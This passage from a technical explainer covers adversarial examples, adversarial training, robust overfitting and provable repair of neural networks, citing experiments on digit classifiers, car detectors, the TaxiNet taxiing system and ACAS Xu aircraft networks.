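Riccio and Tonella also tested two programs that use autoencoders to flag invalid images. Averaged over all the tasks, the programs agreed with people 78% of the time, but in some cases they failed completely. When one generator changed the normally black background of handwritten digits, one of the programs, DAIV, rejected 65 digits that people could read and accepted all 18 images that they couldn't. On large photographs, both programs accepted incoherent patchworks, apparently because the patches contained familiar textures.

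*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) reports a similar result. Seven people and an automated detector judged whether 699 generated images still contained the original object. The detector's judgments matched the people's on 521 images, or 75%. It rejected 99 images in which people could see the object and passed 79 in which they couldn't.

Networks trained to be robust ignore the faint noise that misleads ordinary ones, which might make them better suited to the task. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) compared such networks with 60 people. They generated 1,008 images to which two robust networks confidently assigned different labels, such as "lion" and "race car". For each image, ten people then chose between the two labels.

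Each of the four networks agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. These rates had to average 50%, because the two networks in each comparison always gave different answers and people had to pick one of them. One network could still have matched people much better than the others, but none did. The majority view of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time.

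A fairer test involved 17 other robust networks that hadn't been used to create the images. These networks agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. More robust networks weren't noticeably closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues point out that robustness training constrains a network only within small regions around ordinary photographs, and these images lay outside those regions.

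Programs like these can rank images for people to review, but they make too many mistakes in both directions to discard failures without anyone looking.

### Failures that an attacker could choose

Toledo and colleagues regard faults found on unrealistic inputs as false reports that waste developers' time. That is reasonable if inputs arise by chance. A network that fails on one ordinary input in a billion and handles a million a day would fail about once every three years. But an attacker who has found a failing input can submit it immediately and repeatedly.

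Riccio and Tonella consider tools that make tiny pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary testing, because such changes rarely occur in real photographs unless the camera is faulty. The same counterexample could therefore be a low priority for a camera inside a locked factory but urgent for a filter that checks images uploaded by strangers.

An odd-looking input can still do harm, since in many systems nobody sees the input before the network acts on it. Zhou and Firestone argue that visible alterations are the more practical attacks, because a small rotation or change of size often undoes very faint ones. They mention an odd-looking, colourful sticker that anyone could place next to a banana to make classifiers label the image as a toaster.

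A tester therefore needs to know who can supply inputs and whether a person would notice in time to intervene before giving an odd-looking failure low priority. Static with no recognisable content has no correct label, but an attacker might still use it to trigger a harmful action.

### Judging how much harm an error would do

The people in these experiments judged what an image showed, or how real it looked. They didn't rate the damage an error could cause, which depends on the system around the network. Huang and colleagues' network read an altered 80 sign as 30, which might make a car brake for no reason. Zhou and Firestone imagine an attack that makes a car read 45 as 75 and speed up. Local robustness treats the two errors as equally bad. A tester who knows the car might rate the second as much more dangerous, or rate both as minor if the car also checks limits against a map.

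Judging labels is cheap by comparison. Reznik and colleagues paid $12 an hour for sessions of about 20 minutes. At that rate, 64 participants cost $256 and provided 10,080 usable judgements, or about 2.5 cents each. That figure excludes platform fees and the work of designing the study, which included straightforward attention checks and repeated images to catch careless answers. The team excluded four participants for answering carelessly.

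Crowd workers can't do the same for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, whose inputs are five numbers instead of a picture. Katz and colleagues could dismiss some of their counterexamples only because they knew that the system favours its previous advisory. Even an expert may be unable to tell from the numbers whether a bad advisory would lead to a collision. Finding out requires simulating both aircraft from the failing state through the later advisories.

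## What happens when a network is fine-tuned on the examples found?

If a tester confirms that an adversarial example is a real fault, the obvious next step is to train the network on that input with the correct label. Huang and colleagues suggested this in 2016 but didn't try it. Later experiments show that a network usually learns to classify the added examples correctly, but there is much weaker evidence that it also stops failing on inputs nobody has found yet.

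The two-unit example network shows that fine-tuning can fix a counterexample without removing every violation. With b = −0.1, the network fails at (0.5, 0.01), where y = −0.08. Suppose fine-tuning changes only b and stops as soon as this input passes, which happens at b = −0.02. The share of the square that violates y ≥ 0 falls from 5.1% to 1.0%, so training also fixes many inputs that the search never visited. But (0.5, 0) still gives y = −0.02, and a developer who retested only the original counterexample would miss it. Training on the worst input in the square, (0.5, 0), would have raised b to 0 and removed every violation.

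### Fixed examples and fresh ones

Fine-tuning on found examples can take a single round, in which developers search for failures, add them to the training data with their correct labels, and continue training. The examples stay the same while the weights change, so they may soon stop being the inputs on which the network does worst.

Adversarial training searches again throughout. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) describes it as generating adversarial examples at every training step and using them in place of the original data. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, write the goal as

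min over θ of Σᵢ ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ).

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, xᵢ is a training input, yᵢ is its correct label and δ is a change to the input. The loss ℓ is high when the network gives the correct label a low score. The inner maximization searches for the change within radius ε that raises the loss most. The outer minimization adjusts θ to lower the total loss on those altered inputs. After each adjustment a different change may be the worst one, so the search has to start again. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples keeps the minimization but drops the maximization.

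Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so training programs usually approximate it with about ten steps of PGD. They therefore minimise the loss on the worst inputs PGD found, and this loss can be lower than the true worst-case loss. (Certified training uses a computed upper bound instead.) A network could in principle learn to make PGD fail without becoming more robust, like the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke.

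### Measuring the effect with a verifier

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) tested for this with a verifier in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*. Their network had fewer than 100 hidden units and classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy. They trained a second version adversarially, using PGD. For ten images, they then looked for the smallest change that would make a network classify the image as each of the nine other digits, giving 90 cases per network.

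In each case, an attack first found an adversarial example. Reluplex then checked whether a closer one existed, and the team repeatedly halved the range of possible distances until they knew the minimum to within 0.001. Reluplex finished 38 cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. These are the average distances for the 35 cases it finished on both, measured by the largest change to any pixel on a scale from 0 to 1:

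| Network | Found by the attack | Proven minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.042 | 0.039 |
| Adversarially trained | 0.180 | 0.165 |

The proven minimum rose by a factor of 4.2. A better attack can't overturn this result, because a verifier has ruled out anything closer.

On average, the changes the attack found were about 12% larger than the smallest that cause a failure on the ordinary network, and 11% larger on the network trained with PGD. This gap should have widened if the training had only made failures harder for attacks to find. The attack was also not PGD, so the network hadn't just adapted to one search method. In many cases, though, the smallest change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, usually because the gradient had led the attack away from the nearest failure.

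Training also made 7 of the 35 cases worse, shrinking the smallest change by 12.8% on average. The image's maximal safe radius didn't necessarily shrink in these cases, because each case concerns one wrong label and the radius depends only on the nearest of the nine wrong labels. Still, developers can't assume that every input benefits, and one who tested only a handful of images could easily miss those that got worse.

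The 35 cases probably overstate the average gain, because Reluplex tended to finish on the ordinary network when an adversarial example was close to the input. Over all 90 cases, the distance to the closest known adversarial example rose from 0.061 to 0.203, a factor of 3.3, although many of those distances are only upper bounds because Reluplex ran out of time.

It's also unclear why the trained network was so much easier to verify. Carlini and colleagues checked whether fewer of its ReLU units switched on or off between an image and its adversarial example, and found no significant difference.

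### Training on a verifier's counterexamples

In *Conv-Reluplex*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2021) trained a digit classifier on counterexamples from a verifier and then ran the verifier again. This comes closest to what Huang and colleagues had proposed.

The classifier was a convolutional network. Its early layers extract features from an image, and its last layers use them to choose a label. Reluplex could process only the last layers, so the team defined the region around the features instead of the pixels and allowed each feature value to change by up to 0.6. When Reluplex found a failing set of features, they worked backwards through the earlier layers, solving linear constraints to find an image that would produce those features. If no such image existed, they discarded the counterexample.

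The fine-tuning experiment used 200 generated adversarial images for each of the digits 1, 3 and 6, half for training and half for testing. The new training set had 1,000 images per digit. For 1, 3 and 6, 100 of these were adversarial and 900 were originals, included to keep the network accurate on ordinary digits. After ten passes through this set, accuracy on the held-out adversarial images rose from 0% to 99.65%, while accuracy on the original images fell only from 94.98% to 94.89%.

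The 99.65% is less impressive than it looks because the same tool generated the test images in the same way as the fine-tuning images, against the old network. The result shows that the network learned to handle that type of image, but an attacker would search for failures of the new network.

Running the verifier again is a fairer test, and Xu and colleagues did this for three images, a 1, a 3 and a 6. Before training, the verifier could alter the 3 and the 6 so that the network labelled them 5 or 8. After training, it proved that neither image had a counterexample in the region. The network could originally be made to give the 1 five wrong labels, and two of these, 7 and 9, were still possible after training.

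Three images are far too few to estimate how often the training works. Even if it made only 14% of images robust, at least two of three randomly chosen images would pass about 5% of the time. The proofs also don't directly cover changes to pixels. If the training changed the early layers, a movement of 0.6 in the features may correspond to a different range of images than before, so the two sets of checks may not be comparable. A more convincing experiment would define the region in pixels and recheck several hundred images not used in the training.

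### Adding failures from an image generator

In both digit experiments, each altered image kept the label of the original. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, instead built road scenes by placing pictures of cars on photographs of roads. Because their program chose where to put each car, it could label every failure without a human tester.

A car detector trained on 1,500 generated scenes was tested on 750 others. Its precision (the share of its detections that were correct) and recall (the share of cars it detected) were both about 98%. The generator still found many scenes where the detector failed. On five test sets made up entirely of such scenes, its precision averaged only 60%.

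Adding 750 failures to the training set raised precision on these test sets by 14 to 16 percentage points, depending on the search method. Cropping, flipping and blurring half of the original images, a standard alternative, raised it by 5 points. Performance on the original test set stayed about the same or improved slightly.

This comparison favours training on the failures, because the test images came from the same generator and were also failures of the original network. The team didn't try adding 750 ordinary new scenes, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of choosing failures from the benefit of more varied data.

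Dreossi and colleagues also used the failures to learn which kinds of scene the network got wrong. They recorded the settings of each failing scene in a table and looked for patterns, such as white cars driving away on forest roads. When they searched only scenes that fit these patterns, they found 329 failures in 10,000 attempts, compared with 103 for random sampling. Training on 250 of these 329 failures improved the network almost as much as training on 750 failures from the other searches.

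### The taxiing aircraft

Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) took the diagnosis further in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*. They studied TaxiNet, an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its angle to it, using images from a camera on the right wing. A conventional controller then uses these estimates to steer.

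The team ran TaxiNet in a flight simulator more than 4,000 times, varying the time of day, the clouds, the rain and the starting position. The aircraft had to get within 1.5 metres of the centreline in ten seconds and stay there until the end of the 30-second run. It did so in only 55% of runs, and in 9% it left the runway.

The researchers plotted the results against each setting and found several separate problems. TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning. It also veered off the runway about 1,450 metres along, where another runway crosses and hides the painted lines. On clear afternoons, its performance varied from hour to hour. The researchers noticed that the aircraft's own shadow moved across the picture at those times, and when they switched off shadows in the simulator, the variation disappeared. When they replaced the network's estimates with the true position and angle,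 all the failing runs they retested passed, so the fault lay in the network rather than the controller.

They used this information to design new training sets of the same size as the original:

| Training data | Runs that met the requirement | Runs that left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 9.1% |
| Wide range of times, weather and positions | 82% | 3.9% |
| The same range, sampled more evenly | 83% | 0.6% |
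| Extra weight on the start of the runway and the crossing | 86% | 0.5% |

Most of the gain came from covering the full range of conditions, which fixed the problems with time of day and clouds. Extra images from around the crossing kept the aircraft on the runway there, but it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline. The network trained with these extra images also did worse on the rest of the runway than the networks trained on more balanced data.

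In an experiment reported in an appendix, the team instead fine-tuned the network that had scored 82%, using a training set enlarged by 20%. Its score rose to 85% when the added images came from the general mix, stayed at 82% when they resembled the failures that an automatic search had found, and fell to 73% when all of them were of the crossing.

The car-detector experiment lacked this comparison, and here the ordinary images gave better results. The reason isn't obvious. A high share of difficult images can't fully explain it, because half of the most successful training set also came from the stretch around the crossing. However, the network trained on that set learned from the mixture from the beginning, while the fine-tuned one had to adjust weights that already worked elsewhere. The figures also appear to come from one trained network per method, so the smaller differences could be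 due to chance.

Fremont and colleagues conclude that a 14% failure rate is still much too high for a safety-critical system, though TaxiNet was only a prototype. Their results suggest using failures mainly to find out what the training data lacks. If shadows cause the failures, the developers need images with many different shadows rather than a few more copies of the scenes in which the aircraft went wrong.

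### Forgetting and overfitting

Fine-tuning can bring back faults that earlier training had fixed. In *PaRoT*, Ayers, Eiras and colleagues (2020) liken repairing networks with added training data to playing whack-a-mole. In the car-detector experiment, for example, the best network's precision on first-round failures was 86% after the second round of adding failures. After the third round it was between 71% and 84%, depending on how many new failures the team added, even though the first-round failures were still in the training set. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem when they hid counterexamples in networks.

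Developers should therefore retest the old failures and the ordinary test set after every round, and search for new failures as well.

Adversarial training has another problem, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting. Ordinary networks can usually train for a very long time without getting worse on new images. The team found that adversarially trained networks become less robust on new images after a certain point, while they continue to improve on the training images. These are the shares of test images that the networks got wrong under attack:

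| Images | Lowest during training | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | 62.7% | 85.5% |

ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Attacks on it could change each colour value by up to 4/255, compared with 8/255 for the other datasets.

The simple remedy is to stop training early and keep the most robust version of the network. With early stopping, basic adversarial training had an error rate of 43.2% on CIFAR-10, about the same as the 43.4% reported for a newer method that researchers had regarded as a substantial advance. Much of the apparent progress in training methods had come from choosing when to stop. Rice and colleagues chose the best version by its results on the test images, which makes early stopping look slightly better than it would be in practice. A developer would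 need a separate set of images to make this choice.

### Changes that the training didn't cover

A network that resists one kind of change can still be vulnerable to others. Carlini and colleagues trained their digit network against changes limited by the largest change to any pixel. By that measure, the average distance to the closest known adversarial example more than tripled over the 90 cases, but it rose by only 8%, from 7.49 to 8.13, when they measured the total change over all pixels. The 8% is a rough estimate because most of the total-change figures for the ordinary network come from attacks. Reluplex finished only 6 of those 90 cases.

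Much larger networks show a similar weakness. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports an ImageNet classifier trained against changes with a separate limit on each colour value. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% against changes of that kind, 70.4% when the limit was on straight-line distance, and only 46.7% when the limit was on the total change. The limits aren't directly comparable, so part of the drop could be because the last test was harder.

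The shadow that confused TaxiNet would fall outside all of these limits. A shadow darkens a large patch of the picture by far more than 8/255, so adversarial training that starts from images without shadows never produces one.

### The cost in computing

Attacking every training image takes a lot of computation. Bartoldson and colleagues calculate that a ten-step attack multiplies the computation in each training step by nine. Training their record-setting CIFAR-10 network took 300 million generated images and more than 10^21 arithmetic operations, even though the task only involves sorting tiny images into ten classes.

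Wang and colleagues limited the computation by using only two or three attack steps and training mostly on small images. Their largest network processed 5.12 billion images that were 84 pixels wide, then about 45 million at higher resolutions.

Fine-tuning on a fixed set avoids the repeated attacks, but finding the examples gets harder as the network improves. In the car-detector experiment, the search took about 6 hours in the first round, 14 in the second and 26 in the third. Dreossi and colleagues stopped the fourth after more than 50. They treat the rising search time as an informal sign that the network is getting safer. This inference is reasonable for scenes the generator can produce, because the search sampled them at random, but it doesn't show that failures on real roads are becoming rarer at the same rate.

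### The cost in accuracy

Papers on adversarial training usually report clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, alongside its robust accuracy. They rarely say how well the same network would have done with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, collected this comparison for 186 models from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers. For those whose exact design also had a published result with ordinary training, the average losses were:

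| Images and limit on the attack | Models compared | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per colour value | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, straight-line distance of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per colour value | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, 4/255 per colour value | 30 | 8.5 points |

On CIFAR-10, a typical ordinary network in this comparison misclassifies about 4 images in 100. Losing 7.9 points of accuracy roughly triples that, to about 12. A company whose users mostly submit ordinary photographs would notice the extra errors every day but benefit from the protection only if someone attacked.

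The true drop in accuracy may be larger. Many of the robust CIFAR models had additional training data, and for ImageNet, Bunzel used results from an older recipe for ordinary training instead of an improved one. But the average also includes some old and weak methods, and recent models lose less accuracy. Combining a robust network with an ordinary one can limit the drop. Among the CIFAR-10 models built for the 8/255 limit, such a hybrid came closest to the accuracy of the best ordinary classifier, though it was still 4.3 points behind.

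The losses were much smaller when Xu and colleagues fine-tuned on a few hundred digits (0.09 points), and Dreossi and colleagues saw almost none. But neither group tried to make the network robust around every image. Fixing a limited set of failures requires changing less of the network's behaviour.

### The best results so far

Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, came close to the top of the RobustBench ranking on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 while keeping higher clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the classifier from Wang and colleagues is well ahead of the ranking's leader as Bunzel reported it in July 2026:

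| Images | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | RobustBench leader | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100 | RobustBench leader | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| CIFAR-100 | Wu and colleagues | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet | RobustBench leader | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet | Wang and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

The limit per colour value is 8/255 for the two CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet. The most recent model in the ranking dates from 2024. Researchers still use the networks from Wang and colleagues, and *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests them as the component that processes images for a language model.

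Under attack, even the best networks fail on about a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images and more than half of the CIFAR-100 test images.

### Is the loss of accuracy inherent?

Researchers disagree about why robust networks are less accurate on ordinary images. Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2019 that the trade-off is inherent, so better training can't remove it.

Here is a simplified version of their argument. Suppose one feature of an image points to the correct label 95% of the time, and no small change can reverse it. Suppose also that a hundred other independent features each lean slightly towards the correct label, by 0.3 on average, with random variation of about 1. Each of these is a poor guide alone, but their average varies by only about 0.1, so it points to the correct label 99.9% of the time. An ordinary network will use that average. An attacker who can move every feature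 by 0.6 can then push the average from 0.3 to −0.3 and make the network wrong almost every time. A robust network has to rely on the single strong feature, which limits its accuracy to 95%. More training data wouldn't help, because the conflict between accuracy and robustness comes from the features themselves.

The argument is valid for data like this, but whether photographs resemble such data is disputed. People recognise most of the attacked images as well as they recognise the originals, so better features must exist, and a network might learn them from enough examples.

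Wu and colleagues provide some of the best evidence for this view. They trained the same type of network on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and images from a generative model. Going from real images alone to a mixture with 90% generated images raised clean accuracy from 77.2% to 94.4% and robust accuracy from 56.9% to 73.8%. Since both rose, much of the apparent trade-off between them was due to a shortage of data. The network was a vision transformer, which needs particularly large amounts of data, so other networks would probably gain less.

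More data also seems to reduce robust overfitting. Wu and colleagues trained without early stopping, and tripling the training time still raised robust accuracy by more than a percentage point.

The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Wang and colleagues trained on about a billion web images as well as ImageNet. Their network's clean accuracy of 83.9% is above the median of 82.6% for the ordinary classifiers that Bunzel collected, but well below the best, at 91.0%. Data isn't the only thing that matters, because Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) found in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* that minor changes to a network's design and training can also significantly affect its robustness.

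Even unlimited data would probably leave a gap, though. Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and, extrapolating from the results, predicted that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%. In their small human study, people also scored about 90% on the same kind of attacked images, because roughly one image in ten no longer fits its original label. Pang and colleagues argued in 2022 that a better definition of robustness could reconcile it with accuracy. Under the usual definition, a wrong answer can count as robust, as the altered digits in Tramèr and colleagues' study showed.

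If the extrapolation is right, about ten of the 25 points the best CIFAR-10 networks still lack come from a region that is too wide for some images. Better data, designs and training could recover the other 15, but scaling up current methods alone won't. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance by scaling alone would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors available in 2024.

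## Can a network be repaired until no counterexample is left?

Small networks can often be repaired until no counterexample is left. The standard method, counterexample-guided repair, alternates between finding failures and changing the network to remove them. It stops only when a verifier proves that the required property holds across the whole input region. Fine-tuning on a fixed set of failures can't provide that guarantee by itself. But nobody has shown that the loop always stops, and a repaired network can do worse on inputs outside the region.

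### The repair loop

Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, describe the loop in three steps:

1. Find the cheapest version of the network that passes on every counterexample in a list. The list starts empty, so the first version is the original network.
2. Run a verifier on this version.
3. If the verifier proves the property, stop. Otherwise, add its counterexample to the list and return to step 1.

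"Cheapest" can mean the lowest training loss or the smallest change to the weights. The whole task is then an optimisation problem:

minimise J(θ) subject to s(f_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in the region.

Here θ stands for all the weights and biases, and J is the cost. The function s turns the network's output into a number that is zero or more if the output is acceptable, and negative if it isn't. For the two-unit example network, s is y. For local robustness, s is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label.

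The problem has a constraint for every input in the region, and an optimisation program can't include infinitely many constraints. The loop therefore uses a short list of inputs, which the verifier extends. If the loop stops, the network satisfies every constraint, and no other repair has a lower objective value. This is because any repair of the whole region must also satisfy the constraints for the listed inputs, and step 1 has already found the network that minimises the objective under those constraints. In practice, step 1 usually relies on gradient training, which may find only a local minimum.

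Boetius and colleagues distinguish two kinds of verifier. An optimal verifier returns the worst counterexample, the input with the lowest s. An early-exit verifier returns the first counterexample it finds, as most available tools do. Both are sound and complete in the usual sense, so the difference lies only in which failure they return. (The paper also applies "sound" to falsifiers, meaning that the violations they report are real.)

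### Repairing the example network

Suppose the example network has b = −0.1 and a repair may change only b, by as little as possible. The lowest output in the square is b, which the network produces wherever x2 = 0. If the verifier returns one of these inputs, such as (0.5, 0), the repair sets b = 0. The verifier then proves the property, and the loop ends after one repair.

Now suppose the verifier always returns an input where y = b/2. The first counterexample is (0.5, 0.025), where y = 0.05 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the smallest repair raises b to −0.05. The next is (0.5, 0.0125), where y = −0.025, and b rises to −0.025. Each repair halves b's distance from zero, so b never reaches zero. After ten rounds b is about −0.0001, and a thin strip of failing inputs remains along the bottom of the square.

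Boetius and colleagues give an example where the repair loop converges to the wrong value. A model returns θ − x for inputs x between 0 and 1, and the output must not be negative, so the smallest θ that works is 1. If θ starts at 0, an early-exit verifier could return the counterexamples x = 1/6, 1/4, 3/10, 1/3 and so on, always staying below 1/2. Each repair raises θ just enough to fix the latest counterexample, so θ approaches 1/2, and about half of the region still fails however long the loop runs.

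### When the loop is certain to stop

The paper's results depend on the model, the region and the choice of counterexample:

| Model | Region | Counterexample returned | Does the loop always stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | Worst | Yes |
| Single ReLU or sigmoid unit | Box | Worst, at a corner | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Worst | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Worst | No |
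| Any of these, even a linear model | Any | Any | No |

A linear model on a box of inputs always has a worst input at a corner. Once a corner is on the list of counterexamples, no later version of the model can fail there. A box has finitely many corners, so the repair loop has to stop. The same argument works for a single unit, because increasing any one input can move its output in only one direction. But the number of corners can be enormous, so the loop may still take far too long.

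Boetius and colleagues used this result to repair linear models that predict where a record sits in a database. Each model takes a single number, so every property has two corners. They gave all the corner constraints to an optimisation program at once instead of using the loop. Under the stricter of two error limits, 72% of the models then satisfied their specification, compared with 58% and 30% for two methods that use the loop.

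For unbounded regions, the paper's simplest example requires

ReLU(θ − x) + ReLU(−θ) ≥ 1 for every number x.

Setting θ = −1 solves this, because the second term is then always 1. But the loop minimises ReLU(−θ), which is lowest when θ ≥ 0, so it starts there. Any x ≥ θ is then a worst counterexample, because both terms are zero. The repair that minimises ReLU(−θ) raises θ to at least x + 1, the verifier then finds a larger x, and θ grows without limit, away from −1.

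Most properties in practice concern an ordinary network on a bounded region, and neither argument covers that case. The worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so counting corners doesn't help. The counterexamples can't diverge to infinity either, because the region is bounded.

This case still appears to be open. *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) repeats that the loop is not guaranteed to stop in general. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, studies the related question of how hard it is to decide whether a repair exists. If the changed weights are limited to a finite grid of values, this problem is at most one level above verification in a standard ranking of difficulty. If they can vary continuously, the only upper limit Wurm gives is a complexity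 class outside that ranking, because the unknown weights multiply one another. Many repair tools search continuously and then round the weights, which Wurm says changes the problem, so a developer should verify the rounded network.

### Adding a margin

Requiring repairs to satisfy the property with a small margin can prevent an endless loop. Suppose each repair of the example network must raise the stored counterexamples to y ≥ 0.001 instead of y ≥ 0. Even if the verifier keeps returning inputs with y = b/2, b rises from −0.1 to −0.049, −0.0235, −0.0108, −0.0044, −0.0012 and finally 0.0004. The property holds after six repairs.

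The same idea works for any ordinary network on a bounded region, provided its weights also stay within fixed limits. If one version fails on an input and a later version passes by a margin, their weights must differ by at least some minimum amount. Only finitely many versions can be that far apart within the limits, so the loop must end, either with a proof or with a list of counterexamples that step 1 cannot satisfy. This holds even for an early-exit verifier. But it doesn't answer the original question, because some networks may be repairable only without the margin, and the number of rounds could still be extremely large.

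The repair program in Boetius and colleagues' experiments used a margin of 0.0001, which may help explain why they saw no sign of endless loops with either kind of verifier. The failed repairs either ran out of time or got stuck in step 1.

### Is it worth finding the worst counterexample?

Boetius and colleagues compared the two kinds of verifier by repairing 34 ACAS Xu aircraft networks, and by repairing a digit classifier to satisfy each of 50 sets of robustness properties. Repair with the optimal verifier usually took fewer rounds but was mostly slower overall, because the verifier had to search the whole region each time. Within three hours per repair, the early-exit verifier led to a successful repair in all 84 cases, while the optimal verifier did so for 28 of the 34 aircraft networks and 48 of the 50 digit sets. On two groups of smaller networks, the choice of verifier rarely changed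 the repair time by more than 30 seconds.

They also tried searching with PGD first and calling the verifier only when PGD found nothing more. On the digit classifier, this was the fastest method in 70% of cases, while the early-exit verifier alone was fastest in 26%. PGD was about ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations, which reduced the number of repair rounds. On the aircraft networks, however, PGD generally found no counterexamples. Another falsifier found them quickly, but some of the time it saved was lost because its counterexamples sometimes led to more repairs or a slower final proof.

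The repairs had small side effects. The repaired digit classifiers had a median accuracy of about 97.5% on ordinary test images, roughly the same as before. The repaired aircraft networks typically gave the same advisory as the originals on 99.5% of a large grid of inputs that had not been counterexamples. The lowest figure with the early-exit verifier was 96.4%.

These proofs covered very little, though. Each repaired digit classifier was proven robust only within a radius of 0.03 around 25 training images, and Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that so few images would be of no practical use. The aircraft property was the overly strict one about "clear of conflict", and Katz and colleagues had already judged its violations acceptable. A repair program will enforce a property whether or not it is worth enforcing, so someone should examine the counterexamples before running the program.

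### Calculating a repair with a guarantee

Another approach is to calculate new weights that are certain to satisfy the property, without looping at all. To see how, let the output weights of the example network vary as well as the bias:

y = a1·h1 − a2·h2 + b, with a1 = a2 = 1 and b = −0.1 at the start.

The diagonal x1 = x2 divides the square into two triangles, and the network is linear in each. A linear formula has its lowest value at a corner, so y ≥ 0 holds throughout the square if it holds at the corners of the triangles:

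- at (0, 0), b ≥ 0
- at (1, 0), a1 − a2 + b ≥ 0
- at (0, 1), a1 + b ≥ 0
- at (1, 1), 2·a1 + b ≥ 0

These four constraints are linear in a1, a2 and b, so a standard optimisation program can find the smallest change that satisfies them, which is to raise b to 0 and leave a1 and a2 unchanged.

This works because changing the output layer doesn't affect which ReLU units are on. Changing an earlier layer moves the boundaries where units switch, so the effect on the output is no longer linear. *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) avoids this problem by using two copies of the network. One keeps the original weights and determines which units are on. The other uses the same on/off pattern to compute the output. Changing one layer of the second copy has a linear effect on the output, so the smallest repair of that layer is again easy to compute, and the program can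 also prove that no such repair exists.

They tested this on SqueezeNet, a small image classifier, with 752 photographs that networks often get wrong. The original network classified only 18.6% of them correctly. Repairing a single layer corrected all 752 in about eight and a half minutes and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 5.3 percentage points. Fine-tuning the network until it classified every photograph correctly took over an hour and lowered accuracy by 13 to 15 points. They tried repairing each of ten layers, and for two of them no repair existed. The 5.3-point drop is for the best layer, chosen by its effect on those same ordinary images, so a developer choosing a layer in advance might see a larger drop.

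Fine-tuning came out better in an experiment with foggy digits. The repair had to cover every level of fog between 100 clear digits and their foggy versions. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, on full test sets of foggy and clear digits:

| Method | Foggy digits | Clear digits |
|---|---|---|
| Repair of the second layer | +42.9 | −2.4 |
| Repair of the third layer | +46.0 | −5.9 |
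| Fine-tuning in larger steps | +37.7 | −31.4 |
| Fine-tuning in smaller steps | +60.0 | −3.2 |

With a good step size, fine-tuning improved results on foggy digits the most and did little damage elsewhere. But only the repairs came with a proof for every level of fog along the 100 lines, and they didn't need a search for a good step size.

The method has to list every piece of the region on which the network is linear, and Sotoudeh and Thakur could do this in practice only for lines and two-dimensional slices. For one aircraft network with five inputs, they repaired ten two-dimensional slices. This fixed 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples and broke none of the 5,466 correct inputs they checked. The proof covered only the slices, so it did not rule out the 290 remaining failures. Two-dimensional slices take up no volume in a five-dimensional region, so a network can satisfy the property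 on all ten and still fail almost anywhere else.

### Repairing a whole region

Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, extended the method to regions with more dimensions while keeping a single copy of the network. They first adjust the weights so that no unit switches inside the region, instead of listing the linear pieces. The network is then linear there, so repairing it at the region's corners repairs it everywhere between them.

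Forcing a region to be linear can distort the network. In the example, giving the second unit a bias of −1 would keep it off throughout the square. Setting b = 0 would then satisfy the property, but the output at (1, 0) would be 1 instead of the 0 it would be with the second unit unchanged. Dividing the region into smaller pieces reduces this distortion. If the pieces are the two triangles on either side of the diagonal, the hidden units don't need to change.

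For the same aircraft network, Tao and colleagues divided the regions where five safety properties apply into 230 boxes, and each box into 120 five-dimensional versions of a triangle. The network had known violations, and in 102 seconds their program found weights that satisfy all five properties throughout those regions. The repair guarantees only those five properties, so the network's other advisories could have become worse.

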